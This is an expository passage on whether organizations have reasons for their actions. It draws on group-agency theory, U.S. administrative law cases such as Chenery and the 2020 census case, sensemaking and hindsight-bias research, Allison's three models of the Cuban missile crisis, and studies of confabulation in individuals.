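Systematicity is the most doubtful of the conditions, and List and Pettit call it somewhat controversial. A board has good grounds for treating its findings about a plant differently from its decision to close it. It could vote on the two conditions for closure and let the results determine the decision. The plant would then close, and the record would contain a reason for closing it.

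That solution can override members' views about what to do. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that the loss of pay is bearable. But each worker rejects one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. If they vote on the premises, they adopt a measure that none of them wants. Members may also disagree about which claims are the premises, and List and Pettit concede that there is no independent way to identify them. Someone who is sure that the plant should stay open could take that as a premise and infer that it must be repairable or profitable.

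The directors could instead vote only on closure. The plant would stay open and the board would not contradict itself, but it would have given no reason for its decision. Requiring a large majority has a similar drawback. With three claims, a threshold of more than two-thirds prevents contradiction, and on a board of three that means a unanimous vote. Ames, Boyd and Cruz do not all agree on any of the claims, so the board would have no view, and the plant would probably stay open by default.

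A group can also give a person or a smaller body the authority to keep its judgments consistent. List and Pettit think many corporations implicitly give their directors this authority, though shareholders could revolt. If the board's chair had this power, the chair could close the plant or overturn either finding, and each choice would override a different majority. The chair's own motive would then matter a good deal in explaining the outcome.

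### Is a consistent group an agent?

List and Pettit went on to argue that a group is an agent in its own right if it forms consistent judgments and acts on them. They accept that a group is only people organized in a certain way, but they claim that we can't always work out the group's attitude to a question from what its members think about that question. For example, if the directors vote on premises, the board closes the plant even though two of its three members want it open.

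Collins and Tan, in *Legislative Intent and Agency*, support this kind of view with functionalism, the theory that something is a belief or an intention because of its role among other attitudes and behaviour. For example, a company that believes a plant is unprofitable would normally stop buying machines for it and warn its lenders about the losses. If the company's procedures keep its conduct in line with its official findings, a functionalist can say that it has the belief. Collins and Tan add that unanimity among the members isn't enough. Even if everyone at a university wanted to bring down the government, the university wouldn't have that aim if it hadn't adopted it through its procedures.

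Those who think that only members have reasons reply that the votes and the voting rule already explain everything. Ames and Boyd judged the plant unprofitable, Ames and Cruz judged it beyond repair, and the directors had agreed to follow the rule. On this view, "the board's reason" is shorthand for these facts. This seems right about what an investigator has to find, since both sides need the same minutes and rule. But the shorthand is still useful for saying that the company closed the plant because of those two findings and would have kept it open if either had gone the other way.

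Strategic voting is a more serious problem for the group-agent view. Suppose closure follows automatically from the votes on the two conditions, and Boyd sees that the plant is going to close. She votes that it is profitable, though she doesn't believe it. The board now finds by two to one that the plant is profitable, so it stays open. That finding is the board's official reason, but only Cruz believes it. Treating the board as an agent with its own beliefs would hide a better explanation, which is that Boyd thought the plant was repairable and voted to keep it open.

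Treating groups as agents also has a practical motive. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), who helped identify the problem in courts, observe that Pettit wants to hold the group as a whole accountable for reasoned choice. Employees who lose their jobs can then demand one coherent explanation from the board instead of three incompatible ones. That is a good argument for making the board adopt a consistent position, but it doesn't show that the board had one when it voted.

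### How courts supply a reason

American courts often have to judge the reasons of government agencies, which may have several commissioners and hundreds of staff. The courts require an agency to state its grounds and then judge its decision on those grounds alone, usually without finding out what anyone was thinking.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought some of its preferred shares while the commission, a federal financial regulator, was considering plans to reorganize the company. The commission found no fraud, but it allowed the managers only their purchase price plus interest, while other preferred shareholders received stock in the new company. It said it was applying principles that courts had already established, but the justices found that those principles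 did not support its order. The commission also defended the order by citing its long experience with reorganizations. The justices refused to uphold the order on that basis because the commission had not relied on that experience when it issued the order.

An appeals court may uphold a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason. In *Chenery*, the U.S. Supreme Court would not do the same for the SEC, because Congress had given the SEC, not the courts, the job of making the missing judgment. The SEC then reconsidered the case and reached the same result for a different reason, and the Court upheld it in 1947. The *Chenery* rule therefore ensures that an agency's order has a stated ground, but it can't ensure that the agency found that ground before settling on the result.

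Courts also don't normally question officials about their private thinking. Lawyers often trace this rule to *United States v. Morgan* (1941), a U.S. Supreme Court case about how the Secretary of Agriculture set rates for agents at livestock markets. Together, the two rules usually let a court review an agency's justification without establishing its motivating reason.

In 2019 the U.S. Supreme Court made an exception in *Department of Commerce v. New York*, a case about a plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. The Secretary of Commerce said he was responding to a Justice Department request for better data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, a law against racial discrimination in elections. But internal files showed that he had begun working to add the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he had voting rights in mind. His policy director didn't know why he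 wanted it and thought his own job was to "find the best rationale". Before the Secretary contacted the Attorney General, Commerce officials approached two other offices. Commerce officials also helped write the request that the Justice Department eventually sent.

The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that officials may have unstated reasons alongside the ones they give, and may arrive in office with policies already in mind. It also found that the evidence before the Secretary could support his choice. But it sent the decision back because the only reason he had given "seems to have been contrived". The Court rejected that reason without needing to identify the real one. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate rationale. He feared that opponents of any major policy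 would now demand similar searches for hidden motives.

### Is a legislature a "they" or an "it"?

Courts give legislatures more freedom. As *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* points out, the Supreme Court regularly upholds federal laws on grounds that Congress did not state. But when a law's wording is unclear, judges often ask what the legislature intended. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1992 that "legislative intent" is a contradiction in terms, because Congress is a "they", not an "it".

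Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, distinguishes two strands in this argument. One is that the members of a majority may support a bill for many different reasons, as the liberals and conservatives who extended old-age insurance did. The other is that majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a third of the members rank three bills X, Y, Z, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest rank them Z, X, Y. Two-thirds then prefer X to Y, two-thirds Y to Z, and two-thirds Z to X. Any of the bills could win, depending on the order of the votes, so the result may reflect the choices of whoever set the agenda.

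Jorgensen and Shepsle (1994), in *A Comment on the Positive Canons Project*, describe a coalition that passes a contradictory law on purpose. One faction insists on protecting air quality without exception, and the other on allowing some pollution in clean areas. Neither can accept a compromise, so they put both provisions into the law and leave the courts to resolve the conflict. Jorgensen and Shepsle compare this to choosing an even chance of $100 over a certain $50. Each faction has a reason for passing the law, but a judge cannot find a single policy behind the two provisions, because the coalition deliberately avoided choosing one.

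The legal scholar Richard Ekins replied that adding up members' intentions is the wrong way to find the legislature's. The New Rambler Review's *The Best of All Possible Congresses* quotes his view that a group acts by pursuing a common purpose through "a jointly accepted plan of action". On this account, legislators who disagree about a bill still share a plan for turning bills into law. Collins and Tan doubt that all members share even the general purpose Ekins attributes to them of making law for the common good.

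Collins and Tan base the legislature's intent on its procedures. In Australia, for example, the standing orders require a minister who introduces a bill in the lower house to present an explanatory memorandum and then give a speech in the bill's favour. They treat the memorandum and speech, together with committee reports, the text of the bill and earlier laws, as commitments of the legislature. They say an interpreter should look for the reading that best fits all these commitments, and that it doesn't matter whether individual members "vote for reasons or at random".

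This gives judges something definite to consult, but it makes the legislature's intent a poor guide to why a law passed. If the members had voted at random, the memorandum would still contain the official purpose, even though the law had passed by chance. Collins and Tan's account therefore works better for explaining what a law means than what motivated it.

Doerfler accepts that a group can have an intention most of its members know nothing about. A corporation's members have agreed to leave legal strategy to its chief lawyer, so the corporation can intend to settle a lawsuit because the lawyer does. But members of Congress have not agreed to treat the views of a bill's sponsors as authoritative. He concludes that Congress intends little beyond making the text law, and that judges should interpret a statute as if a single author had written it, while recognizing that the author is fictional.

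### What a group needs before it can have a reason

The examples of the corporation's lawyer and the board that votes on premises suggest that the procedure must determine which considerations count as the group's own, either through a vote or by giving someone authority to speak for the group on that subject. They also suggest that it must give someone the job of noticing when those considerations conflict with each other, or with what the group is about to do, and the power to resolve the conflict.

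Finally, the action must depend on the considerations the group has adopted. The three directors would meet this condition if they voted honestly on whether the plant was unprofitable and whether it was beyond repair, and were bound to close it only if both were true. The board could then have a motivating reason for closing the plant that two of its members did not regard as sufficient, because each rejected half of it. An organization may have such a procedure for closing plants but not for setting prices, so it can have reasons for some of its actions and not for others.

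The minutes alone can't establish that the action depended on the findings. If the directors had agreed over dinner to close the plant and then asked the company secretary to write up findings to support the decision, the minutes could have looked the same.

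## Are an organization's reasons made up after it acts?

Directors who agree over dinner to close a plant and then order findings to support the closure know they are justifying a decision they have already made. But people can also supply a reason afterwards in good faith, and the organizational psychologist Karl Weick built his theory of sensemaking around this. According to Glynn and Watkiss's *Of Organizing and Sensemaking* (2020), he thought people organize partly through sensemaking, which means interpreting what they have already done in order to explain and justify it.

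### Acting first and explaining later

*Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 2005) defines sensemaking as putting circumstances into words that people can understand and act on. The bakery that drifted into supplying hospitals can illustrate its steps.

First, people act. A bakery driver has loaves left over, a hospital kitchen asks for them, and the driver agrees. Other drivers do the same. Then something interrupts the routine and makes people look back. Suppose a bank asks the owner what kind of business it would be lending to. She notices some results of the drivers' actions, such as the hospitals' regular payments, but overlooks a school that cancelled after a month. She explains what she noticed with a story that the bakery specializes in customers who can't do without a delivery. Finally, she acts on the story by spending the loan on a van for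 early deliveries to hospitals.

Weick used the word "enactment" for the way people help create the circumstances they later interpret. The hospitals have planned their breakfasts around years of deliveries at five in the morning. The owner treats the demand for early bread as a fact about the market, although her own drivers helped create it. The van will probably bring in more hospital orders, which will seem to confirm her story.

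The story also has to be plausible, which for Weick means that it is coherent, fits what people remember and gives them enough information to act. It doesn't have to be accurate. The owner can't research the whole history of the hospital trade before she answers the bank, and a rough account is enough to choose a van.

She can tell this story sincerely, because the hospitals do depend on her and she may have forgotten that she ever saw the business differently. The story is false only as an explanation of why the bakery took its first hospital order. It took that order because a driver had spare loaves. If the driver also came to believe the story about that order, that would be confabulation, a sincere but false account of one's own reasons.

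### How knowing the outcome changes the past

Weick's theory implies that accounts of a decision will probably change as people learn more about what followed. The best-known evidence for one such change, hindsight bias, comes from experiments with students in Israel. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three of these experiments.

In the first, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying which outcome had happened. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of them read something false.

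Students who read no outcome gave a British victory a 33.8 per cent chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2 per cent. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38.4 per cent, compared with 21.3 per cent among those who read no outcome. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons using four events. In all of them, students who had read an outcome thought it more likely than students who had read none, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

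Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp setbacks. In one set of students, those who had read that the British won rated the relevance of this fact 5.78 on average on a seven-point scale, while those who had read that the Gurkhas won rated it 4.11.

These changes may be reasonable, because a Gurkha victory would be evidence that the Gurkhas were strong, and Fischhoff accepted that people could learn from an outcome this way. In the second experiment, he therefore asked 80 students to answer as they would have done without knowing what happened. They still gave the reported outcome a probability 9.2 points higher than students who hadn't known it did. In the third, students guessed how others who didn't know the outcome had answered, and knowing the outcome themselves raised their guesses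 by 8.7 points.

Fischhoff describes another study whose participants were more like a manager recalling a decision. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they estimated the chances of events such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the visits, they tried to remember their estimates. They recalled giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that hadn't.

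Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found a fairly large average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two, from 2024 and 2025, failed. The effect may therefore depend more on the people and materials than the original result of 24 out of 24 suggests, but the large successful replication makes it hard to dismiss.

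Hindsight could mislead people in an organization about both successes and failures. A manager whose gamble succeeded may remember having had good reasons for it. After a failure, an investigator may think a warning was obvious when it was one of fifty ambiguous messages that week.

### Chief executives two years later

In *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, Golden (1992) tested how well chief executives remembered their firms' strategies. The executives described their current strategies and, two years later, recalled what those strategies had been. Fifty-eight per cent of the later accounts disagreed with the earlier ones, which Golden had validated. The errors seemed to be systematic, and Golden suggested that the executives had either forgotten or were trying to make their past conduct look good.

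Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, reexamined the study and thought the problem was less serious. They argued that researchers can use retrospective reports if the questions produce reliable and valid answers. Golden (1997), in *Further remarks on retrospective accounts in organizational and strategic management research*, replied that their reexamination left out important aspects of the original research and compared it with unsuitable studies.

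The wording of questions could greatly affect executives' answers. *Opening Pandora's Box* (Starbuck and Mezias, 1996) gives the example of two managers who both know that their industry grew by 10 per cent. One calls the industry "dynamic" and the other calls it "static", because they are used to different rates of growth. When Starbuck and Mezias asked executives whether their organizations were "organic" or "mechanistic", one wanted to know if this meant "do we grow it or do we make it?" An executive who reads a label differently after two years could give a different answer without having forgotten anything. Some of Golden's 58 per cent may therefore reflect the questions rather than the executives' memories.

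Golden also asked executives what their firm's strategy had been, not why the firm had adopted it. An executive could remember the strategy correctly but be wrong about the reason for it. The study is good evidence against relying on a single interview held long after the fact, but it can't show how often executives misremember their motives.

The result of a decision can change what people remember about how they worked together. *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance* (Rosenzweig, 2007) describes experiments in which the psychologist Barry Staw told some groups that they had performed well and others that they had performed badly, although all had done about equally well. Those told they had done well remembered more cohesion, better communication and more openness to change.

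Rosenzweig found the same pattern in writing about companies. When the computer maker Dell began to struggle, commentators called it complacent, even though its managers had been looking for new sources of growth since the late 1990s and had expanded into storage, printers and televisions. Collecting more accounts doesn't solve this problem if they all come from people who know how the company did. *Built to Last*, a bestseller about successful companies, drew on more than 3,000 documents, but Rosenzweig argues that many of its sources had the same bias.

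### Interviews that put events in order

Interviews may also make a decision look tidier than it was. *The Limitations of Participant Recollection in the Modeling of Organizational Decision-Processes* (Schwenk, 1982) compared theories based on interviews with theories based on records or direct observation. Researchers who relied on interviews typically described phases in which managers identified a problem, developed options and then selected one. Witte, who examined companies' correspondence about buying data-processing systems, found no such phases. People gathered information, developed options, evaluated them and made choices throughout the process. They were busiest at the start and just before the final choice.

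A footnote in one of the interview-based studies shows how researchers can make decision-making look more orderly. In 1976, years before he criticized the search for decisions, Mintzberg and two colleagues published a model of decision-making in phases. In some cases, their research assistants had reported work on a solution but no choice afterwards. Mintzberg and his colleagues assumed the assistants had left the choice out, so they included one in their examples. Schwenk points out that the garbage can model, in which people can work on a problem for a long time without reaching a choice, could explain these cases without assuming an omission.

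Schwenk's comparison doesn't prove that the records were right. Letters leave out conversations and private thoughts, and the studies covered different decisions. Speakers at EGOS (2014), a European conference on organizations, noted that minutes may cover the main points but omit the discussion that puts them in context.

Schwenk suggested comparing several people's recollections of a decision. They should agree on the order of its phases if it really had them. If it didn't, each person may still remember an orderly process, but with the events in a different order. This check is useful, but colleagues who have told each other the story for years may agree even if the phases never happened. Schwenk also recommended pairing interviewers who hold opposing theories, because leading questions can change what people recall.

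The Honda managers recalled a muddle when they told Pascale about their arrival in America, so a bias towards order is unlikely to explain their account. But they were speaking about two decades later, when they knew that the muddle had ended in success.

### When an inquiry settles the story

After a disaster, a public inquiry may have to choose between conflicting accounts, and its version carries official authority. Andrew Brown studied inquiry reports as their writers' attempts to make sense of events. *Making Sense of Inquiry Sensemaking* (Brown, 2000) analyses the language of the report on Beverley Allitt, a nurse who murdered children in her care at an English hospital in 1991. A later article, *Authoritative sensemaking in a public inquiry report*, examines Lord Cullen's report on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform where an explosion and fire killed 167 people in 1988.

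Brown argued that such reports are narratives that follow strict conventions and use various devices to appear true to life. They also tell the story in a single voice, and so "impose a particular version of reality on their readers".

Suppose two factory supervisors disagree about whether one warned the other about a faulty valve. The transcript of the inquiry's hearings contains both versions, but the inquiry's report states that the warning never reached the control room. Journalists and safety trainers will probably read only the report, and the company will rewrite its procedures to fix the failure the report describes. The supervisor's claim to have given the warning then disappears from most later accounts, even if the inquiry had only slightly more reason to reject it than to accept it.

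However, analysing how a report persuades readers can't show that its conclusions are false, because a report that is right about the valve could use the same conventions as one that is wrong. Inquiries can often obtain documents and compel witnesses to answer questions, so their accounts may be much better than the ones they replace. Brown's work is a reason to check a report's conclusions against the underlying evidence, particularly where witnesses disagreed.

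An official account can also be overturned. After the crush at Hillsborough football stadium in 1989, the original inquests recorded the deaths as accidental. The victims' families contested this for more than two decades, and in 2016 a jury at new inquests found that the victims had been unlawfully killed.

### Was there an earlier reason?

When someone explains a decision afterwards, that doesn't show that the organization had no earlier reason for it. The studies of memory depend on people having held earlier views. Fischhoff needed people's original predictions about Nixon to show that they later misremembered them. Golden could identify errors in executives' accounts of their past strategies only because the executives had described those strategies two years earlier, and 42 per cent of the later accounts agreed with the earlier descriptions.

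Records from before the outcome can help an investigator tell an earlier reason from one made up later. They can discredit an official reason, as the Commerce Department's files did in the census case, or support one, as an early written plan to abolish a farm subsidy would. A lack of records would leave the question open, since people often don't write down their reasons.

It also matters whether someone wrote the record before the decision or only before its result. Suppose the directors close the plant in March, write up their findings in April, and learn the next year whether the closure saved money. The result can't have influenced their findings, but they could still have made up the findings to justify the closure. A February memo would be better evidence, though its author might have written it to support a decision the directors had already made in private.

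A defender of Weick could reply that even an honest February memo is a story about earlier acts, such as years of putting off repairs. That may be so, but if the directors read the memo and then closed the plant because of it, they had a motivating reason when they acted, even if they had arrived at that reason by looking back.

Similarly, the bakery owner's story about serving hospitals may be her real reason for buying the van. Suppose she then refuses a larger contract from a supermarket because the early deliveries would suffer. An investigator could check that explanation against her loan application, which she wrote before the supermarket's offer. But to find out why the bakery took its first hospital order, the investigator would do better to ask the driver.

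## Why does the Cuban missile crisis have three different explanations?

The political scientist Graham Allison thought that explanations of government action depend on what an investigator takes a government to be. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969), he explained the same American decision three times, using a different picture of government each time.

On 14 October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed sites in Cuba where the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles. President John F. Kennedy learned of them two days later and assembled about fifteen advisers, known as the ExCom. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade to stop more weapons from arriving, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Allison's article concentrated on the blockade. In his 1971 book, *Essence of Decision*, he also asked why the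 Soviet Union had sent the missiles and why it withdrew them.

### One chess game, three kinds of player

Allison compared foreign policy to a chess game that someone watches on a screen without seeing who moves the pieces. The viewer would probably assume that one player was trying to win. But several organizations could each be moving its own pieces by a fixed routine, or several people with different aims could be bargaining over every move. The table shows the kind of answer that goes with each possibility.

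| | Rational actor | Organizational process | Bureaucratic politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what acts | A government with one consistent set of aims | A loose group of organizations | Officials with different jobs, aims and power |
| What counts as an explanation | An aim that made the action a sensible choice | The routines that produced the action | The bargaining that led to the action |
| Why send the missiles? | To reduce the American lead in nuclear weapons | The Soviet forces had many medium-range missiles but few that could reach America from home | Different officials saw the missiles as answers to different problems |
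| Why a blockade? | It was firm but less dangerous than an attack | Routines affected when the Americans found the missiles and which options looked workable | Advisers whom Kennedy trusted united against an air strike |
| Why withdraw them? | American forces were stronger, so holding out was too risky | Leaders could not fully control the forces carrying out their orders | Each leader needed terms that he could defend to colleagues |

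### The government as one person

In the rational actor model, an investigator starts with what a government did and looks for an aim that the action would have served well. Allison's example is how the analysts Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush explained the Soviet deployment. They argued that a small number of medium-range missiles would have been enough to protect Cuba. The Soviet Union was also installing longer-range missiles, which cost more and were easier to spot, so they concluded that it wanted to reduce the American lead in nuclear weapons.

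The same method presents the blockade as the best of six options. Doing nothing would have made American promises look worthless, and diplomacy would have given the Soviet Union time to finish the sites. A secret approach to Fidel Castro, Cuba's leader, would have failed because Soviet troops controlled the missiles. An invasion or an air strike would have killed Russians and might have led to a Soviet attack on West Berlin. A blockade showed determination but left Khrushchev to decide whether to risk a naval clash in a region where the United States was much stronger.

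Allison acknowledged that an imaginative analyst can find a rationale for any government action. If nobody in the government acted on that rationale, it is only a justification for the action.

### The government as a set of routines

In the organizational process model, leaders head organizations that handle problems by standard procedures. They can choose among the organizations' existing programmes but can't change them much at short notice, so the best explanation of what an organization does today is usually what it was doing yesterday. For example, the Soviet ground forces controlled the country's missiles until 1960 and were mainly interested in a war in Europe. This helps explain why the Soviet Union had more than enough medium-range missiles but was slow to build ones that could cross an ocean. It doesn't explain who thought of sending medium-range missiles to Cuba.

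Allison's organizational account of the blockade begins with when the missiles were discovered. A CIA agent saw the back of a missile on 12 September, but agents' reports typically took 9 to 12 days to reach Washington. On 19 September the heads of American intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. On 4 October a committee ordered a flight over western Cuba, but the CIA and the Air Force then argued about whose pilots should fly it. The successful flight took place ten days after the order.

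Routines also affected the options. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first preferred a "surgical" air strike that would destroy only the missiles. The Air Force started from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba, so its version also included airfields, storage depots and artillery, and required at least 500 individual flights. American manuals classified the missiles as mobile, which suggested that some might escape a smaller strike. Officials did not learn until the second week of the crisis, after Kennedy had announced the blockade, that moving a missile and setting it up again took six days.

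### The government as a bargaining table

The bureaucratic politics model explains a decision as the result of bargaining among officials who see different sides of a problem and have different amounts of influence. The result may be something none of them intended. Allison's third account of the blockade starts with the congressional elections due that November. Republicans were attacking Kennedy for being weak on Cuba. In September he had replied that there were no offensive missiles there and had promised to act if any appeared. When he learned of the missiles, his first reaction was "He can't do that to me!" Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, argued at first that it made little difference whether a missile came from Cuba or from the Soviet Union. That may have been true militarily, but it did not help Kennedy, who had publicly committed himself to act.

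McNamara soon came to support a blockade. The president's brother, Robert Kennedy, compared a surprise air strike to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. On 17 October, while the president was campaigning in Connecticut, the two men formed a coalition with his speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen. The president trusted these three more than the supporters of an air strike, who included the military chiefs. The Air Force's mistaken estimate then gave the coalition its strongest argument. Allison thought the president might have ordered the strike if any one of these circumstances had been missing.

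### Does the president choose the bargainers?

Allison's bargaining model includes the saying that where officials stand depends on where they sit, meaning that their jobs largely determine their views. Krasner's *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) pointed out that this described the ExCom poorly. The secretary of defense argued for restraint, and Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, had no department to defend. Robert Kennedy and Sorensen were loyal to the president rather than to any department.

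Krasner mainly objected that a president chooses most of the bargainers and decides whose advice to hear. Kennedy could also overrule them, as he did on 27 October when the ExCom wanted to bomb an anti-aircraft site. Engine failure and bad weather accounted for about half of the ten-day delay, so the quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force did not explain all of it. Krasner thought the real puzzle was why Kennedy risked nuclear war over missiles that he knew did not greatly change the military balance, and found the answer in Kennedy's values. Krasner also worried that blaming the bureaucracy would give leaders an excuse for their own choices.

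This is a strong objection to treating Kennedy as one bargainer among many. It is weaker against the organizational model, because choosing his advisers did not give Kennedy a correct estimate of how quickly the missiles could move. Krasner accepted that Allison was more convincing about how the government carried out its decisions. The Navy, for example, was forcing Soviet submarines to the surface while Kennedy didn't know it had made contact with Soviet vessels. Allison also suspected that the Navy had failed to move the blockade closer to Cuba when Kennedy told it to, though he admitted that his reconstruction was partly speculative.

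David Welch tested the models more systematically in a 1992 article, which Hoyt (2000) lists among the high-profile critiques of the bureaucratic approach. Welch compared the predictions of the organizational and bargaining models with what historians knew about the crisis, and found little support for the stronger predictions. Officials' jobs were not a reliable guide to their preferences or influence, and leaders could override routines more often than the organizational model implies.

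One of Allison's own predictions also fits the crisis badly. Writing about the Vietnam War, he argued that strong supporters of a war rarely decide that it isn't worth fighting, so a government usually surrenders only after power has shifted to other people. Removing missiles is a much smaller step than surrendering in a war. Still, Khrushchev, the strongest supporter of deploying the missiles, reversed the decision within a week of Kennedy's announcement, and his colleagues did not remove him until 1964.

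### Are there really three models?

Testing the models requires knowing what each one assumes, which Bendor and Hammond (1992) found surprisingly hard to work out in *Rethinking Allison's Models*. They classified models of policymaking by whether there is one decision maker or several, whether several share the same goals, how rational they are, and how much they know. The organizational and bargaining models could both describe several imperfectly rational people with conflicting goals and incomplete information. For instance, Allison used the quarrel over the U-2 flight to illustrate organizational behaviour, but two agencies competing for control of a flight could equally well illustrate bargaining.

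Bendor and Hammond thought the rational actor model was clearer but much too simple. Allison mostly looked for one Soviet aim, although a rational government can pursue several at once. He also gave little attention to how each government's best choice depended on what it expected the other to do.

They illustrated this with a small game. The Soviet Union either sends missiles to Cuba or doesn't, and the United States watches the island either closely or casually. The Soviet Union prefers to send missiles only if the Americans are watching casually, while the Americans prefer to watch closely only if missiles are coming. Whatever the two sides do, one of them would have done better by choosing differently, so each side has to be unpredictable.

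Let q be the probability that the Soviet Union sends missiles. In the example, watching closely is worth 1 to the United States if missiles come and −1 if they don't. Watching casually is worth −1 if they come and 2 if they don't. The two policies are equally good for the United States when

1·q − 1·(1 − q) = −1·q + 2·(1 − q)

which gives q = 0.6. The Soviet Union then sends missiles with a probability of 60 per cent. The Americans likewise watch closely just often enough that the Soviet Union expects to do equally well whether it sends missiles or not.

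With these payoffs, which are only illustrative, the game can explain why a Soviet deployment was fairly likely, but it gives the Soviet Union no reason to send missiles on this occasion rather than hold back. Even a perfectly rational government could therefore lack the kind of reason that an investigator using the simple model would look for.

### What the tapes and archives changed

Allison first wrote about the crisis using the public record and interviews with people who had taken part. Better evidence came in the 1990s, when most of Kennedy's secret recordings of many of his meetings became public. The recordings have an advantage over memoirs because the speakers did not know how the crisis would end. But Kennedy knew he was being recorded, so his own remarks may not have been entirely candid.

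In recordings of the first day of meetings, Robert Kennedy raises the possibility of an invasion and asks whether an incident could provide a pretext for one, although Allison wrote that he had looked for an alternative to the air strike from the outset. Kennedy later supported the blockade, so the coalition Allison described was real, but not all of its members had opposed an attack at first.

The biggest change concerned American nuclear missiles in Turkey. On 27 October Khrushchev publicly demanded their removal in exchange for removing his own from Cuba. In the recordings, Kennedy argues repeatedly that most people would think this a fair trade, while many of his advisers object. That evening he sent his brother Robert to tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the missiles in Turkey would be gone within a few months, but that the Soviet government must not make this public.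 Only a few members of the ExCom knew. Robert Kennedy's memoir, published after his death, obscured the agreement, and in 1989 Sorensen admitted that he had edited the text to hide it.

Kennedy's private agreement to trade weakens the explanation that Khrushchev gave way because Kennedy refused to. But the offer may not have caused the withdrawal. Soviet records indicate that on 25 October Khrushchev was already willing to remove the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. He also seems to have argued for a retreat on 28 October before his colleagues heard Dobrynin's report. American military strength and the fear of war may therefore have been enough to make him withdraw, with the trade making the retreat easier to accept.

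Soviet documents strengthened another explanation, that Khrushchev wanted to protect Cuba. Horelick and Rush had ruled this out because the deployment was larger than the defence of Cuba required. But notes from a meeting of Soviet leaders on 21 May 1962, months before the crisis, start with the question of how to help Cuba hold out. They also describe the plan as an offensive policy, which supports the view that Khrushchev wanted to improve the Soviet Union's position against the United States. As Bendor and Hammond had argued, he could have had both aims. Even if an action wasn't the best way to achieve an aim, that aim may still have played a part.

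*Blundering on the Brink* (2023), by the historians Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok, draws on newly released Soviet military files. It describes a plan that relied on palm trees to hide the missiles, because a Soviet delegation had wrongly reported that the trees would give enough cover. Allison's book had explained the poor concealment mainly by routine, suggesting that Soviet crews built the sites as they would have at home, where they had no need to hide them. The files suggest that the planners did think about concealment, but that hardly anyone who knew the island checked their assumption about the trees. Routine could still explain the distinctive layout of the sites, which helped American analysts recognize them.

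Allison revised his book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1999 with the historian Philip Zelikow, drawing on the recordings and some of the Soviet material. In the new edition, the organizational process model became "organizational behavior". Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argued that the revision did not explain the crisis and left some of the original's conceptual problems unsolved. New documents could correct what Allison had written about Robert Kennedy or Turkey, but could not settle what separates an organizational explanation from a bargaining one.

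### Where the explanations compete

Some of the disagreement disappears when an investigator specifies what the decision is being compared with, as a contrastive explanation requires. Kennedy's values and his promise in September help explain why he acted rather than doing nothing. Intelligence routines help explain why he faced the choice in mid-October rather than three weeks earlier. Both explanations can be true, and neither explains why he chose a blockade rather than an air strike.

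The accounts do compete on that question. If the Air Force's estimate was decisive, Kennedy would have ordered a strike had its commanders promised that a small one would work. Krasner thought Kennedy might have distrusted such a promise, because military advice had misled him before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. A blockade also allowed him to order a strike later. On 21 October, the day before his announcement, Kennedy called in Air Force experts and asked again about a surgical strike, and their commander would guarantee no more than 90 per cent effectiveness. Kennedy's asking again suggests that the estimate still mattered to him. But planners had a workable version ready by the end of the following week, and he did not use it. That doesn't settle the question either, because by then the blockade was in place and Khrushchev was negotiating.

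An investigator who had read every public document in 1970 would have been wrong about what Kennedy offered Khrushchev, because the people who knew had agreed to keep the offer secret. Recordings and archives have since made it much easier to establish what particular people knew, said and offered on particular days, but they help less with weighing one person's motives against each other. The notes from May 1962 connect the missiles with both protecting Cuba and an offensive policy, but they don't show whether Khrushchev would have sent them for either purpose alone, and he may never have considered the question.

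## How well do individual people know their own reasons?

People who decide something alone can be wrong about why they did it, and not only because they forget. In several well-known experiments, psychologists asked people to explain a choice within minutes or even seconds of making it, and many gave explanations that were false or left out something important. Even a long and honest interview with Khrushchev, then, might not have settled why he sent missiles to Cuba. If individuals can't reliably report their own reasons, it may be unfair to expect organizations to.

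### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 passers-by said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When asked whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

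In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words before a word association task. Some pairs, such as "ocean-moon", were related to later answers, such as "Tide" when students were asked to name a detergent. Learning these pairs doubled the frequency of the related answers, from 10 to 20 per cent on average. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

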